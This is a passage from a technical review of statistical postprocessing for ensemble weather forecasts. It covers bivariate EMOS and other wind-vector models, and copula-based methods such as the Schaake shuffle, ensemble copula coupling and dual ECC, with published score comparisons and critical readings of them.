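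The observed wind was u = 1.45 and v = −0.53 m/s. In both forecasts it fell inside the ellipse that should contain the wind 25 per cent of the time, but the local ellipse was about 35 per cent smaller in area. Most of that difference comes from the smaller variance of u, and the correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent.

### The 2008 test

The test covered 19,282 forecasts for 79 stations on 291 days of 2008, all 48 hours ahead. Besides the raw ensemble and Independent EMOS, Schuhen and colleagues included ensemble copula coupling (ECC), which rearranges separately corrected values in the rank order of the raw ensemble. They also included error dressing, which adds 35 past error vectors to the ensemble mean. The table gives the scores of the local versions. The mean error is the average distance between the observed wind and the centre of the forecast distribution. The reliability index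 adds up how far the bars of the multivariate rank histogram are from equal height, so 0 means a flat histogram.

| | Energy score (m/s) | Mean error (m/s) | Reliability index | Values used for the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.47 | 3.01 | 0.53 | 8 members |
| Independent EMOS | 2.28 | 2.60 | 0.21 | 10,000 draws |
| ECC | 2.16 | 2.78 | 0.07 | 8 members |
| Error dressing | 2.07 | 2.87 | 0.01 | 35 members |
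| Bivariate EMOS | 1.87 | 2.61 | 0.03 | 10,000 draws |

The energy score of bivariate EMOS was 24 per cent lower than that of the raw ensemble and 18 per cent lower than that of Independent EMOS. Ignoring a correlation of 0.3 should worsen the score by only about 0.3 per cent, so the 18 per cent difference, like the gap between the regional versions, is far too large to be an effect of correlation.

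The comparison was uneven, because a small sample scores worse than the distribution it comes from. If the forecast is calibrated, the expected energy score of m random draws is 1 + 1/m times that of the full distribution, or 12.5 per cent worse for eight draws. Eight draws from the bivariate EMOS distribution would therefore score about 2.10, close to the 2.16 of ECC, so most of the difference between these two methods comes from sample size. Error dressing remains about 8 per cent worse after the same adjustment for 35 draws.

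Sample size cannot explain the score of Independent EMOS, however, because Schuhen and colleagues computed it from 10,000 draws, as they did for bivariate EMOS. The scores can be checked against the mean errors. For a calibrated bivariate normal forecast, the energy score equals the mean error divided by √2, because the score reduces to half the average distance between two draws, and two draws lie on average √2 times as far apart as one draw lies from the centre. For bivariate EMOS the formula gives 2.61/√2 = 1.85, and the reported score is 1.87. For Independent EMOS it gives 1.84, but the reported score is 2.28.

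The centre of the forecast was right, so producing 2.28 would require distributions about 2.3 times too wide or about five times too narrow. The hump in the rank histogram of Independent EMOS suggests that they were too wide. Yet Schuhen and colleagues describe its variances as essentially identical to those of bivariate EMOS. ECC also drew its values from the Independent EMOS margins, and it scored about as well as eight draws from a calibrated forecast should. Most likely, the independent forecasts were sampled or scored incorrectly, though the published figures cannot prove it.

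The 18 per cent gain is therefore not evidence that modelling the correlation helps. The test does show that bivariate EMOS gives well-calibrated wind forecasts that are more accurate than the raw ensemble. The method also works for wind speed, which Schuhen and colleagues computed from 100 wind vectors drawn from each distribution. The local version had a CRPS of 1.07 m/s, against 1.08 for a truncated normal EMOS fitted to speed alone and 1.34 for the raw ensemble. The regional version was slightly worse than its speed-only counterpart, at 1.15 against 1.11.

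The German weather service began using the method at Frankfurt Airport in December 2012 to help air traffic managers decide when to close a runway or change the direction of operation. Schuhen, Alberts and Buchhold (2013), in *Local bivariate calibration of ensemble wind forecasts at Frankfurt/Main Airport*, report that the raw ensemble gave uncalibrated probabilities for strong winds across and along the runways. They applied bivariate EMOS, with the cosine formula, to eight ensemble runs a day at lead times of 1 to 15 hours, and the corrected forecasts were well calibrated.

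### Shifting and stretching the ensemble

Bivariate EMOS replaces the members with a distribution for one place and time. Some users need the members themselves, for example to simulate a power grid hour by hour. Pinson (2012), in *Adaptive calibration of (u,v)-wind ensemble forecasts*, used nearly the same regressions but applied the result to each member. For the west–east component, the corrected value of member j is

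u_j* = μ_u* + (σ_u*/σ_u) · (u_j − ū)

where μ_u* and σ_u* are the corrected mean and standard deviation and σ_u is the standard deviation of the raw members. Suppose the ensemble mean is 4 m/s and its standard deviation 1 m/s, and the regression corrects these to 4.6 and 1.5. A member at 5 m/s then moves to 4.6 + 1.5 × 1 = 6.1 m/s. The south–north component gets its own shift and stretch.

Shifting and stretching each component by a straight-line formula preserves the correlation between u and v and the rank order of the members in each. Each member can therefore still be followed across places and lead times. Pinson chose not to correct the correlation, because that would have required new draws from a fitted distribution. Because it makes no new draws, the method is better suited to the 50 members of the ECMWF ensemble than to an ensemble of eight.

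The corrected mean of u depends on both ū and v̄, and so does the corrected mean of v:

μ_u* = θ₀ + θ₁ū + θ₂v̄

This allows for a wind direction that is systematically wrong, since a turned arrow mixes the two components.

Pinson also updated the coefficients after each new forecast case, with one step that increases the likelihood, instead of refitting them on a moving window. Each update multiplies the weight of older cases by 0.996, which gives an effective memory of 250 forecasts, or 125 days at two forecasts a day. An update for 4,560 grid points and 25 lead times took about 12 minutes on a laptop.

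Pinson tested the method on ECMWF forecasts over Europe from December 2007 to November 2009, comparing them with ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of the actual weather on the model grid. The results therefore do not show how well the method works at stations. The correction lowered the energy score by 5 to 25 per cent over the first two to three days, and the benefit faded after that. In a 48-hour example, the stretching factors ranged from 0.8 to 6.25, and most were below 2.5. The ensemble needed narrowing over Germany and the Netherlands. The corrected rank histograms were fairly flat, with somewhat too many observations outside the ensemble's range.

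The joint correction lowered the energy score by about 1 per cent on average compared with correcting u and v independently. The joint version also used both components to predict each mean, so the improvement cannot be attributed to modelling correlation alone.

### A mixture of wind distributions

In 2013, Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery extended BMA to wind vectors in *Probabilistic Wind Vector Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*. The forecast is again a weighted sum, but each member now has a joint distribution for both wind components.

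The bias correction for member k is a_k + B_k·f_k, where f_k is the member's wind vector, a_k a constant vector and B_k a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrix can turn and stretch the forecast wind. Over the Pacific Northwest in 2003, the matrix reduced the error much more than the constant did. For the member that used the US global model, the root-mean-square error of the wind vector was 8.45 knots before correction, 8.35 with the constant alone and 7.26 with both.

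The remaining errors had heavier tails than a bivariate normal distribution. Sloughter and colleagues therefore kept the direction of each error vector but raised its length to the power 4/5, which shrinks large errors the most. An error of 5 knots becomes 3.6 and an error of 20 knots becomes 11.0. The transformed errors fitted a bivariate normal distribution well, with one covariance matrix for all members. Sloughter and colleagues warn that another data set may need a different power or no transformation.

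On 48-hour forecasts for 2003, BMA had a better energy score than both the raw ensemble and the long-run distribution of observed winds, and much flatter rank histograms than the raw ensemble. The covariance matrix around each member does not depend on the forecast, so BMA has no equivalent of the cosine formula. Schuhen and colleagues did not include BMA in their 2008 comparison, so the two tests do not show which method is better.

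### Valleys, rotation and a second test of the correlation

A weather model with a coarse grid may represent a mountain valley with the wrong orientation or leave it out. In that case a forecast of west wind can carry information about the north wind that a station will actually measure. Lang, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework*, built a model that can learn such a rotation. Distributional regression means that every parameter of the forecast distribution, including the correlation, depends on predictors, and that one procedure estimates them all together. The means take the form

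μ_u = α₀ + α₁ū + α₂v̄

where α₀ varies smoothly with the day of the year, and α₁ and α₂ vary smoothly with both the day of the year and the forecast wind direction. The two variances have a similar form. For the correlation, the most flexible version used wind direction and speed, with the effect of speed depending on direction.

Lang and colleagues tested the method on ECMWF forecasts for 15 sites in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in plains, Alpine foreland and Alpine valleys. They trained on four years of data and tested on the two years from February 2014, at lead times of 12 to 72 hours. By adding one feature at a time, they could measure what each contributed to the energy score:

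- Separate regressions for u and v, with zero correlation, improved on the raw ensemble by about 10 per cent in the plains and 45 per cent in the valleys.
- Letting the model use both components and rotate the wind improved the score by a further 7 per cent at Innsbruck and 2 per cent at Hamburg.
- Modelling the correlation added about 1 per cent in the valleys and made no clear difference elsewhere.

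The gain in the valleys was 5 per cent in the logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to correlation. At both Innsbruck and Hamburg, taking the correlation from the raw ensemble's 50 members gave slightly worse forecasts than assuming no correlation.

Lang and colleagues' explanation is that the correlation parameter describes the errors that remain after the regression corrects the means. At Hamburg, where the ensemble is good, these errors are small and nearly uncorrelated. At Innsbruck the ensemble gives little information, so the forecast is close to the long-run distribution of winds in the valley, and the correlation captures some of the valley's shape. Because the benefit of modelling the correlation was so small, they proposed that weather services could correct the two components separately, with both as predictors, which is simpler and loses little skill.

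They also ran the 2012 method on their data, fitting it station by station with a 40-day window and two cycles in the cosine. It performed about as well as their separate regressions with zero correlation. The comparison is not exact, because their regressions used four years of training data and allowed for the seasons. Even so, if the correlation formula gave the 2012 method an 18 per cent advantage, the method should have performed clearly better than the regressions.

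### Vine copulas, boosting and networks in 2026

Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, compared seven models on 24-hour ECMWF forecasts for 60 German stations. They trained the models on 880 days from January 2016 to May 2018 and tested them on the 944 days from June 2018 to December 2020. Four of the models use a bivariate normal distribution.

Independent EMOS predicts each component's mean from that component's ensemble mean and unperturbed control run, and its spread from the ensemble's standard deviation. Bivariate EMOS adds a correlation that depends on the product of wind direction and wind speed. The formula is linear in the direction measured in degrees, so it treats winds from 1 and 359 degrees as very different although they are nearly the same. Lang and colleagues had used smooth cyclic functions, which avoid this problem.

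Boosted bivariate EMOS uses gradient boosting to select predictors for each of the distribution's five parameters. The 15 candidates are the ensemble mean, control run and standard deviation of u, v, temperature, pressure and humidity.

The bivariate network uses the same 15 predictors and extends the distributional regression network of Rasp and Lerch from two outputs to five. Buchner and colleagues averaged the parameters from ten training runs.

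The other three models use vine copulas, which do not require a normal distribution. A normal copula imposes the same kind of dependence on every pair of variables. A vine copula instead combines many copulas for two variables at a time, and each can have a different form, such as one that links only the extremes. With a single predictor x, the forecast density is

f(u, v | x) = f(u) · f(v) · c₁(u, x) · c₂(v, x) · c₃(u, v; x)

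Here f(u) and f(v) are the long-run densities of the two components at the station. The factors c₁ and c₂ are copula densities that adjust them for the value of the predictor. The factor c₃ describes the dependence between u and v that remains once the predictor is known, and it equals 1 if none remains. Each further predictor adds another pair of factors like c₁ and c₂. The name Y-vine comes from the model's diagram, in which u and v branch off the end of the chain of predictors to form a Y.

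An algorithm adds one predictor at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most after a penalty for complexity. Of the three vine models, one allows only normal pair copulas, another allows any from a list of standard formulas (parametric), and the third also allows shapes estimated freely from the data.

| | Energy score | Variogram score | Logarithmic score | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
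| Independent EMOS | 1.1862 | 0.4207 | 3.3836 | 0.0588 |
| Bivariate EMOS | 1.1858 | 0.4160 | 3.3741 | 0.0505 |
| Boosted bivariate EMOS | 1.1137 | 0.3827 | 3.2598 | 0.0631 |
| Bivariate network | 1.0813 | 0.3647 | 3.1933 | 0.1357 |
| Vine, normal pairs | 1.1185 | 0.3819 | 3.3240 | 0.1290 |
| Vine, parametric pairs | 1.1138 | 0.3820 | 3.2736 | 0.0193 |
| Vine, parametric and free pairs | 1.1147 | 0.3829 | 3.2768 | 0.0204 |

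The network had the best average on all three scores and the best energy score at 53 of the 60 stations. In Diebold–Mariano tests on the energy score, it was significantly better than both simple EMOS models at about 98 per cent of stations and better than boosted EMOS at about 87 per cent. Fitting it for all stations took 28 minutes, compared with 294 minutes for the parametric vine. The vines' logarithmic scores look slightly better than they should because Buchner and colleagues left out three test days on which those scores were infinite.

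The reliability index here comes from a different histogram, which shows how the observation's energy score ranks among the scores of draws from the forecast. By this measure, the two flexible vines were almost perfectly calibrated, and the network was the worst calibrated of the seven.

Buchner and colleagues cite a rule that a histogram falling from left to right indicates overconfidence, but the published spreads suggest that the network was underconfident. The fourth root of the determinant of the covariance matrix measures the size of the forecast ellipse, and for the network it averaged 1.275 m/s. If the observed winds followed these distributions, the average energy score would be at least 0.886 × 1.275, or 1.13. The actual score was 1.08, so the observations lay closer to the forecasts than the distributions implied, and the distributions were on average too wide. If so, a simple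 correction of the spread could further improve the network, the best model in the comparison.

### Extra predictors against correlation

Buchner and colleagues conclude that methods that include the dependence between the components outperform those that ignore it, but their scores support a narrower conclusion. Only independent and bivariate EMOS differ solely in the correlation. Adding it lowered the energy score by 0.03 per cent and the variogram score by 1.1 per cent.

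The energy score was 6.1 per cent lower for the boosted version of bivariate EMOS than for the original. The boosted version has more predictors and can use each wind component to predict the other. The network lowered the score by another 2.9 per cent with the same predictors, probably because it can learn nonlinear relationships and pools the data from all stations. The study did not test a boosted model or network with the correlation fixed at zero, so it is unclear how much of these gains, if any, came from modelling the correlation better.

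The vines' flexible dependence also improved the scores only slightly. The parametric vine and boosted EMOS chose from the same 15 predictors and had practically the same energy score, 1.1138 and 1.1137. The vine was better calibrated, and only about a tenth of its pair copulas were normal, so a normal distribution probably does not fully describe German winds. But the vine, unlike boosted EMOS, also estimates the long-run distributions of u and v freely, so its better calibration may not come from the dependence alone.

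Joint modelling should help most where the two components remain strongly correlated after the regression. This remaining correlation was weak at most of the 60 stations but much stronger at two, Dogern and Kandern-Gupf. The wind at Kandern-Gupf comes mainly from three directions, a pattern that no single ellipse can reproduce. There, the vine with freely estimated pairs had the best variogram score of all the models and an energy score about as good as the network's. The simple EMOS models gave the worst forecasts, with or without the correlation.

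## Restoring dependence by reordering or by a Gaussian copula, 2004–2017

A bivariate wind model needs one correlation per station and lead time, but a multivariate normal distribution for L margins needs L(L − 1)/2. That is 4,950 for temperature at 100 stations, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for the 900 million margins that Schefzik and colleagues counted in one forecast. Storing that many correlations as four-byte numbers would take 1.6 million terabytes, and no archive holds enough past forecasts to estimate them. A multivariate normal distribution also requires every margin to be normal, which rules out rain and wind speed.

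Forecasters therefore correct each margin with EMOS or another one-variable method, then join the corrected margins with a copula. By Sklar's theorem, they can use any copula. It can come from past observations, the raw ensemble, or a normal distribution fitted to past forecast errors.

### The Schaake shuffle

Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004), in *The Schaake shuffle*, studied rain and temperature forecasts up to 14 days ahead for stations in and around four US river basins. They corrected the output of a global model with a separate regression for each station and added random errors to obtain 100 forecasts. At lead times below five days, the correlations between stations were considerably lower in these forecasts than in the observations. At longer lead times they were close to zero, presumably because the random errors, which were independent between stations, made up most of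 the forecast.

Their remedy changes only the order of the corrected values:

1. Choose N past dates, where N is the number of members wanted.
2. For each margin, take N values from the corrected distribution.
3. For each margin, rank the observations from the N dates.
4. Give member n the corrected value that has the same rank as the observation on date n.

All stations, variables and lead times use the same dates. If date 3 was the wettest of the N dates at two neighbouring stations, member 3 gets the highest corrected rainfall at both. According to Schefzik's *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2016), the original shuffle takes dates from other years within seven days of the forecast's calendar date. With this method, Clark and colleagues recovered almost all of the observed correlation between stations and between variables, and the persistence from one day to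 the next.

The method copies the rank order of past observations, called the dependence template, onto the corrected forecasts. It chooses these observations by time of year, without regard to the current weather. Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues, in *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (2017), illustrate the problem with a rain forecast for the Lake Mendocino area in California, issued on 9 January 2010. The corrected distributions had almost no rain for the first 66 hours and unusually heavy rain from 72 to 120 hours. The template consisted of the rain observed after the same date in the previous 11 years. The shuffle therefore arranged both the near-zero and the unusually heavy amounts in the pattern of ordinary January rain. Scheuerer and colleagues doubt that the resulting sequences are physically realistic.

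The method also needs observations at every forecast location, so it cannot be applied directly to model grid points without stations. However, N can be as large as the archive allows.

### Ensemble copula coupling

Schefzik and colleagues used the raw ensemble as the template and named the method ensemble copula coupling (ECC). A few researchers had already reordered forecasts this way without describing it as a copula method.

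Suppose a four-member ensemble forecasts temperatures of 11, 14, 12 and 15 °C and wind speeds of 6, 3, 5 and 2 m/s. Correcting each variable separately gives temperatures of 12, 13, 14 and 16 °C and wind speeds of 2, 4, 5 and 7 m/s. Member 1 had the lowest raw temperature and the highest raw wind speed, so it receives the lowest corrected temperature, 12 °C, and the highest corrected wind speed, 7 m/s.

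| Member | Raw temperature | Rank | Corrected temperature | Raw wind | Rank | Corrected wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the raw ensemble, warmer members had lighter winds, and the corrected members keep this pattern. Pairing the sorted lists of corrected temperatures and wind speeds would instead have given the warmest member the strongest wind.

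Each margin still contains the same four corrected values, so its CRPS does not change. Reordering requires only one sort of the members per margin, which is feasible even for millions of margins. COBASE and the score-optimised templates that Lakatos proposed in 2026 keep the reordering step but take the ranks from other sources.

### Four ways to draw the corrected values

ECC needs M values from the continuous corrected distribution, one for each member, and the choice of values affects the scores. For example, let the corrected temperature in the four-member ensemble be normal with mean 14 °C and standard deviation 2 °C.

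- **ECC-Q** takes evenly spaced quantiles, at the levels 1/(M + 1), …, M/(M + 1). For four members these are the 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent points, or 12.3, 13.5, 14.5 and 15.7 °C.
- **ECC-R** takes M random draws. By chance, all four might be warm.
- **ECC-S** divides the probability scale into M equal parts and picks one random level in each, so one value comes from the coldest quarter of the distribution, one from the next quarter, and so on.
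- **ECC-T** fits a smooth distribution S to the raw members and moves each member x to the same percentile of the corrected distribution F, so that the new value is F⁻¹(S(x)). If S is normal, the four members become 11.5, 15.3, 12.7 and 16.5 °C.

ECC-T preserves the uneven spacing of the raw members, including the gap between 12 and 14 °C, while ECC-Q replaces it with the spacing of the corrected distribution. If S and F are both normal, ECC-T is the shift and stretch that Pinson applied to wind components in 2012.

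The stratified sampling in ECC-S comes from *A Stratified Sampling Approach for Improved Sampling* (2016), which compares it with random draws and evenly spaced quantiles on rain forecasts for the Xixian basin in China.

Schefzik and colleagues recommend ECC-Q. In the example, its range runs from the 20 to the 80 per cent point, so it should contain the observation 60 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate for a calibrated four-member ensemble. The levels (m − ½)/M would give a slightly better expected CRPS, but in this example their range would contain 75 per cent of the observations, so the ensemble would look overdispersed.

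### The German case study

Schefzik and colleagues also applied ECC to their separately corrected forecasts for airports in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg. The margins came from BMA, trained on the most recent 30 days at each airport. Each energy score below covers one variable at all three airports.

| Energy score | Temperature (°C) | Pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
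| Corrected separately | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| ECC-Q | 1.927 | 1.428 |
| ECC-T | 1.934 | 1.442 |
| ECC-R | 1.945 | 1.454 |

For pressure, ECC-Q lowered the energy score by 3 per cent compared with separate correction and made the multivariate rank histogram much flatter. For temperature, whose errors are almost uncorrelated between the airports, reordering had practically no effect.

Part of the 3 per cent may come from sampling, because the scores for separate correction involved random sampling, averaged over 100 repetitions. ECC-R may therefore be the fairer comparison. It was 1.3 per cent better than separate correction for pressure and 0.8 per cent worse for temperature.

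The effect on temperature is easier to see at short distances. Separate correction had left the map of Germany speckled, but ECC made the temperature pattern of each corrected member smooth again while keeping the bias correction.

### What ECC takes over from the raw ensemble

ECC copies the ranks of the raw ensemble, so it also copies any errors in the ensemble's dependence. Schefzik and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust the weather model's dependence, because the model's equations link temperature, pressure and wind physically, but they recommend checking it. For pressure at the three airports, they compared scatterplots of one ensemble forecast with observations from the month before and found very similar patterns, though they do not expect such agreement every day.

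The corrected ensemble also has only as many members as the raw one. Drawing several random samples and reordering each by the same ranks adds members but no new rank patterns. ECC further assumes that the members are exchangeable.

Dry weather is a problem for ECC because members without rain all tie at zero, and ECC breaks ties at random. Suppose 30 of 50 members are dry at some point, but the corrected distribution has only a 40 per cent chance of no rain, which corresponds to 20 dry members. Ten of the dry members, chosen at random, must then receive some rain. If the ties are broken separately at each grid point, the rain added to these members will be scattered over the map.

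### The Gaussian copula approach

A normal distribution can also supply the copula when the margins are not normal. Schefzik and colleagues note that this idea has a long tradition in spatial statistics. Gel, Raftery and Gneiting used it for maps of forecast temperature in 2004, and Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting combined it with BMA for temperature in 2007 and for rain in 2008. They avoided estimating thousands of correlations by assuming a simple structure, such as correlation that depends only on the distance between two places.

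In *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas*, Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir applied the approach to several weather variables at one place, where distance cannot supply the structure. Lerch, Baran and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-based comparison of multivariate ensemble post-processing methods*, set it out in four steps:

1. For each past day and margin, compute the PIT value F(y) of the observation y and convert it into a standard normal value z = Φ⁻¹(F(y)).
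2. Estimate the correlation matrix of these z values over all past days.
3. Draw random vectors **Z** from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and this correlation matrix.
4. Convert each component back with today's corrected distribution: X = F⁻¹(Φ(Z)).

Suppose a draw has the values 1.0 for temperature and −0.5 for wind speed. If today's corrected temperature distribution is normal with mean 14 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the temperature becomes 16 °C. The wind speed becomes the 31st percentile of its own distribution, whatever its shape.

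Rain needs special treatment in the first step. If the forecast gave a 40 per cent chance of no rain and the day stayed dry, the z value could be anything up to −0.25, so one has to infer it from that range instead of computing it exactly.

The z values measure how far the observation departed from the corrected forecast. The approach therefore estimates the dependence between forecast errors, whereas the Schaake shuffle copies the dependence between weather values. These dependences can differ greatly. Suppose two cities have the same predictable temperature, which varies over the year with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and a correlation of 0.3. The correlation between the observed temperatures is then (64 + 0.3 × 2.25)/(64 + 2.25), or 0.98. A template made of observations from random days of the year would make the forecast errors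 in the two cities almost identical.

Möller and colleagues tested the approach on the University of Washington's eight-member ensemble, with 48-hour forecasts for 60 stations in 2008. The five variables were daily maximum and minimum temperature, pressure, rain and maximum wind speed. They corrected each with BMA and estimated one correlation matrix per station from 2007 data.

At Seattle-Tacoma Airport the correlations were weak. The largest was 0.24, between maximum and minimum temperature, and the correlation between maximum temperature and pressure was −0.20. The correlation between minimum temperature and pressure was stronger in eastern Washington and eastern Oregon, where it was typically below −0.4.

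| 60 stations, 2008 | Energy score | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.881 | 0.161 |
| Corrected separately | 0.586 | 0.071 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.585 | 0.066 |

The copula lowered the energy score by only about 0.2 per cent. The correlations were too weak for it to fall much further, and the score is not very sensitive to them. The reliability index improved slightly on average and more clearly at Seattle-Tacoma, where it fell from 0.047 to 0.019.

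Möller and colleagues use one correlation matrix for all days, although pressure, wind and rain may be related differently during a passing front than in a calm high-pressure system. They concede that this may be an oversimplification, but in preliminary tests on their data, letting the correlations change over time brought essentially no benefit.

A Gaussian copula also links extremes only weakly. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.5 and one exceeds its 95th percentile, the other exceeds its own 95th percentile about 24 per cent of the time. At the 99.9th percentile, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. Two neighbouring valleys may well flood together more often than that. Möller and colleagues suggest using another copula when joint extremes are the main concern.

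Finally, the approach draws its values at random. The expected CRPS of fifty random draws from a calibrated distribution is 2 per cent worse than that of the distribution itself. The evenly spaced quantiles of ECC-Q largely avoid this loss.

### Choosing past dates that resemble today's forecast

Clark and colleagues had already suggested drawing the Schaake shuffle's dates from days that resembled the forecast. Schefzik put this into practice. For each past date d, he measured how far the ensemble forecast for that date was from today's:

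Δ = √[ (1/L) Σ (x̄ − x̄_d)² + (1/L) Σ (s − s_d)² ]

Here x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of today's ensemble at one place, x̄_d and s_d are the same quantities for the past date, and the sums run over all L places. The method uses the observations from the N dates with the smallest Δ as the template. Variables with different units have to be standardised first.

Choosing dates with similar forecasts brings the template closer to the dependence between forecast errors. If the forecasts on all chosen dates were identical, the observations would differ only because of forecast errors, so their rank order would be that of the errors.

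Schefzik tested the method on 24-hour ECMWF temperature forecasts for Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest, which are 50 to 210 km apart. The test covered 3,985 days from 2003 to 2013. All corrected forecasts had 50 members and the same EMOS margins, fitted on the preceding 50 days.

| | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.241 | 0.333 |
| Independent EMOS | 1.976 | 0.323 |
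| EMOS, shuffled by random past dates | 1.998 | 0.300 |
| EMOS with ECC | 1.957 | 0.270 |
| EMOS, shuffled by similar past dates | 1.952 | 0.265 |

Compared with Independent EMOS, ECC lowered the variogram score by 16 per cent and the similarity-based shuffle lowered it by 18 per cent. Both lowered the energy score by only about 1 per cent. Using random past dates as the template gave a worse energy score than assuming independence. The resulting rank histograms were hump-shaped, which here indicates too much correlation, as expected from a template that mixes summer and winter days.

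Schefzik drew random dates from the whole record, whereas the original Schaake shuffle draws them from the same time of year, so the test does not show how the original method would have performed. The similarity-based shuffle was only slightly better than ECC, and Schefzik reported no significance test for the difference. In practice, the similarity-based shuffle does not require exchangeable members and allows their number to be chosen freely, although increasing it from 50 to 80 made almost no difference in this test.

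### Matching the corrected distributions instead

Scheuerer and colleagues saw two drawbacks to using Schefzik's criterion for river forecasting. It needs past forecasts, and archives of these are usually shorter than the observation record. At long lead times, forecasts also resemble the weather that follows so little that similar forecasts are weak evidence of similar weather. Scheuerer and colleagues instead looked for a set of past dates whose observed values, taken together, resemble today's corrected distributions.

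They forecast six-hourly temperature and rain up to 15 days ahead for the sub-basins of four Californian rivers. The Russian River has seven sub-basins, which makes 840 margins. The candidate dates came from 60 years of observations, within a 91-day window around the calendar date. To select 60 of these 5,460 dates, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a 99 per cent interval for temperature in every sub-basin and at every lead time. Discard the dates on which too many observed temperatures fell outside their intervals, until about 500 dates remain.
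2. For rain, compare the distribution of the values observed on the remaining dates, F_H, with the corrected forecast distribution, F, using the divergence D = ∫ [F_H(x) − F(x)]² dx. Add up D over all sub-basins and lead times.
3. Calculate how the total would change if each date in turn were left out, and discard the dates whose removal lowers it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, going from about 500 dates to 420, then 340, and so on down to 60.

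The divergence has the same form as the CRPS, with the cumulative distribution of past observations in place of the step function at a single observation. Testing every possible set of 60 dates would take far too long, so the method removes dates, in batches rather than one at a time to save computation. Where the forecast is no better than the long-run distribution, almost any dates fit equally well, so the choice depends mostly on the places and lead times where the forecast has skill.

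The margins came from an 11-member US reforecast for 1985 to 2010, corrected by an EMOS regression for temperature and a censored, shifted gamma distribution for rain. The table shows forecast skill for three-day rainfall totals over the whole Russian River basin, averaged over all lead times. A value of 0.287 means a CRPS 28.7 per cent lower than that of a forecast based on long-run frequencies.

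| Skill for three-day rainfall | Members | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Schaake shuffle | 11 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Standard Schaake shuffle | 60 | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| Minimum-divergence shuffle | 11 | 0.268 | 0.211 | 0.271 |
| Minimum-divergence shuffle | 60 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.296 |
| ECC-Q | 11 | 0.275 | 0.215 | 0.276 |
| ECC-R, six samples of 11 | 66 | 0.271 | 0.211 | 0.278 |

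With the minimum-divergence method, 11 well-chosen dates worked about as well as 60 ordinary ones. Most of the gain came at shorter lead times, and after about a week the two shuffles performed similarly. ECC performed about as well as the minimum-divergence shuffle at short lead times but lost skill faster as lead time increased, since the raw ensemble's rain patterns looked little like real ones after about a week. Careful date selection made little difference for three-day temperature averages.

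The basins also clearly show ECC's main weakness. The weather model's forecasts of temperature differences between neighbouring sub-basins contained little or no information, and in some basins they were negatively correlated with the observed differences. ECC copied these patterns and had particularly poor variogram scores. None of the methods could fix the problem, because part of the error was in the corrected margins.

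Scheuerer and colleagues then fed the temperature and rain forecasts into the river forecasting system of the US weather agency, NOAA. The minimum-divergence shuffle also gave better streamflow predictions than the standard shuffle. The river models had been calibrated on data from the same years, so this test was not fully independent.

### Dual ECC and sudden jumps

ECC can produce unrealistic sequences in time when the correction greatly widens the ensemble. Suppose 20 members forecast the wind at a turbine with a standard deviation of only 0.2 m/s, and one member moves from third-lowest to tenth-lowest between two hours. In the raw ensemble this is a change of about 0.2 m/s. If the corrected distribution has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, ECC-Q turns it into a jump of about 2 m/s, although the weather model did not forecast a gust.

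In *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues addressed this with dual ECC, which adds information about how forecast errors persist from hour to hour:

1. Apply ordinary ECC, which turns each raw member x into a corrected member x̃.
2. For each member, compute the correction c = x̃ − x at every lead time.
3. Multiply the sequence of corrections by the square root of the error correlation matrix R, to get č = R^(1/2) c. The matrix R contains the correlations between past errors of the ensemble mean at different lead times.
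4. Add č to the raw member x, and use the rank order of the results as the new template for the corrected values.

The matrix R^(1/2), which gives R when multiplied by itself, smooths the corrections. If the errors at two successive hours have a correlation of 0.7, it turns corrections of 2 and −1 m/s into 1.5 and −0.2 m/s, so the difference between the two hours falls from 3 to about 1.6 m/s. The smoothed numbers only determine the ranks, so the corrected values and the calibration at each hour stay the same. Dual ECC reduces to ordinary ECC if errors at different hours are uncorrelated, if the ensemble needs no correction, or if every member needs the same constant shift.

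Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested dual ECC on the German weather service's 20-member high-resolution ensemble. They forecast hourly wind speed 100 metres above the ground at seven stations, up to 21 hours ahead, from March to May 2013. The margins came from bivariate EMOS with a 45-day training window. The correlation between errors was 60 to 80 per cent when they were one hour apart and near zero when they were more than about ten hours apart. This pattern changed little over the three months, which supports using past errors regardless of the weather situation.

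Fast fluctuations were on average about twice as large in the ECC sequences as in the observations, but close to the observed size in the dual ECC sequences. Both methods clearly improved on the raw ensemble's energy score. On the variogram score of order 1, weighted towards neighbouring hours, ECC did slightly worse than the raw ensemble and dual ECC did better. For the largest hourly increase in wind speed during the day, which matters to grid operators, dual ECC improved on the raw ensemble but ECC did not. The trial covered only three months and seven stations and tested only dependence in time, so it is weak evidence of how well the methods handle dependence between places or variables.

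### Member-by-member correction and operational use

In 2015, Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem proposed member-by-member correction, which needs no reordering. It shifts and stretches the raw members themselves, as Pinson had done with wind components, and so keeps their rank order. According to Lerch and colleagues, Schefzik showed in 2017 that the method is a variant of ECC. It corresponds to ECC-T, which also transforms each member with an increasing function. Like ECC, it therefore cannot repair wrong ranks or add members.

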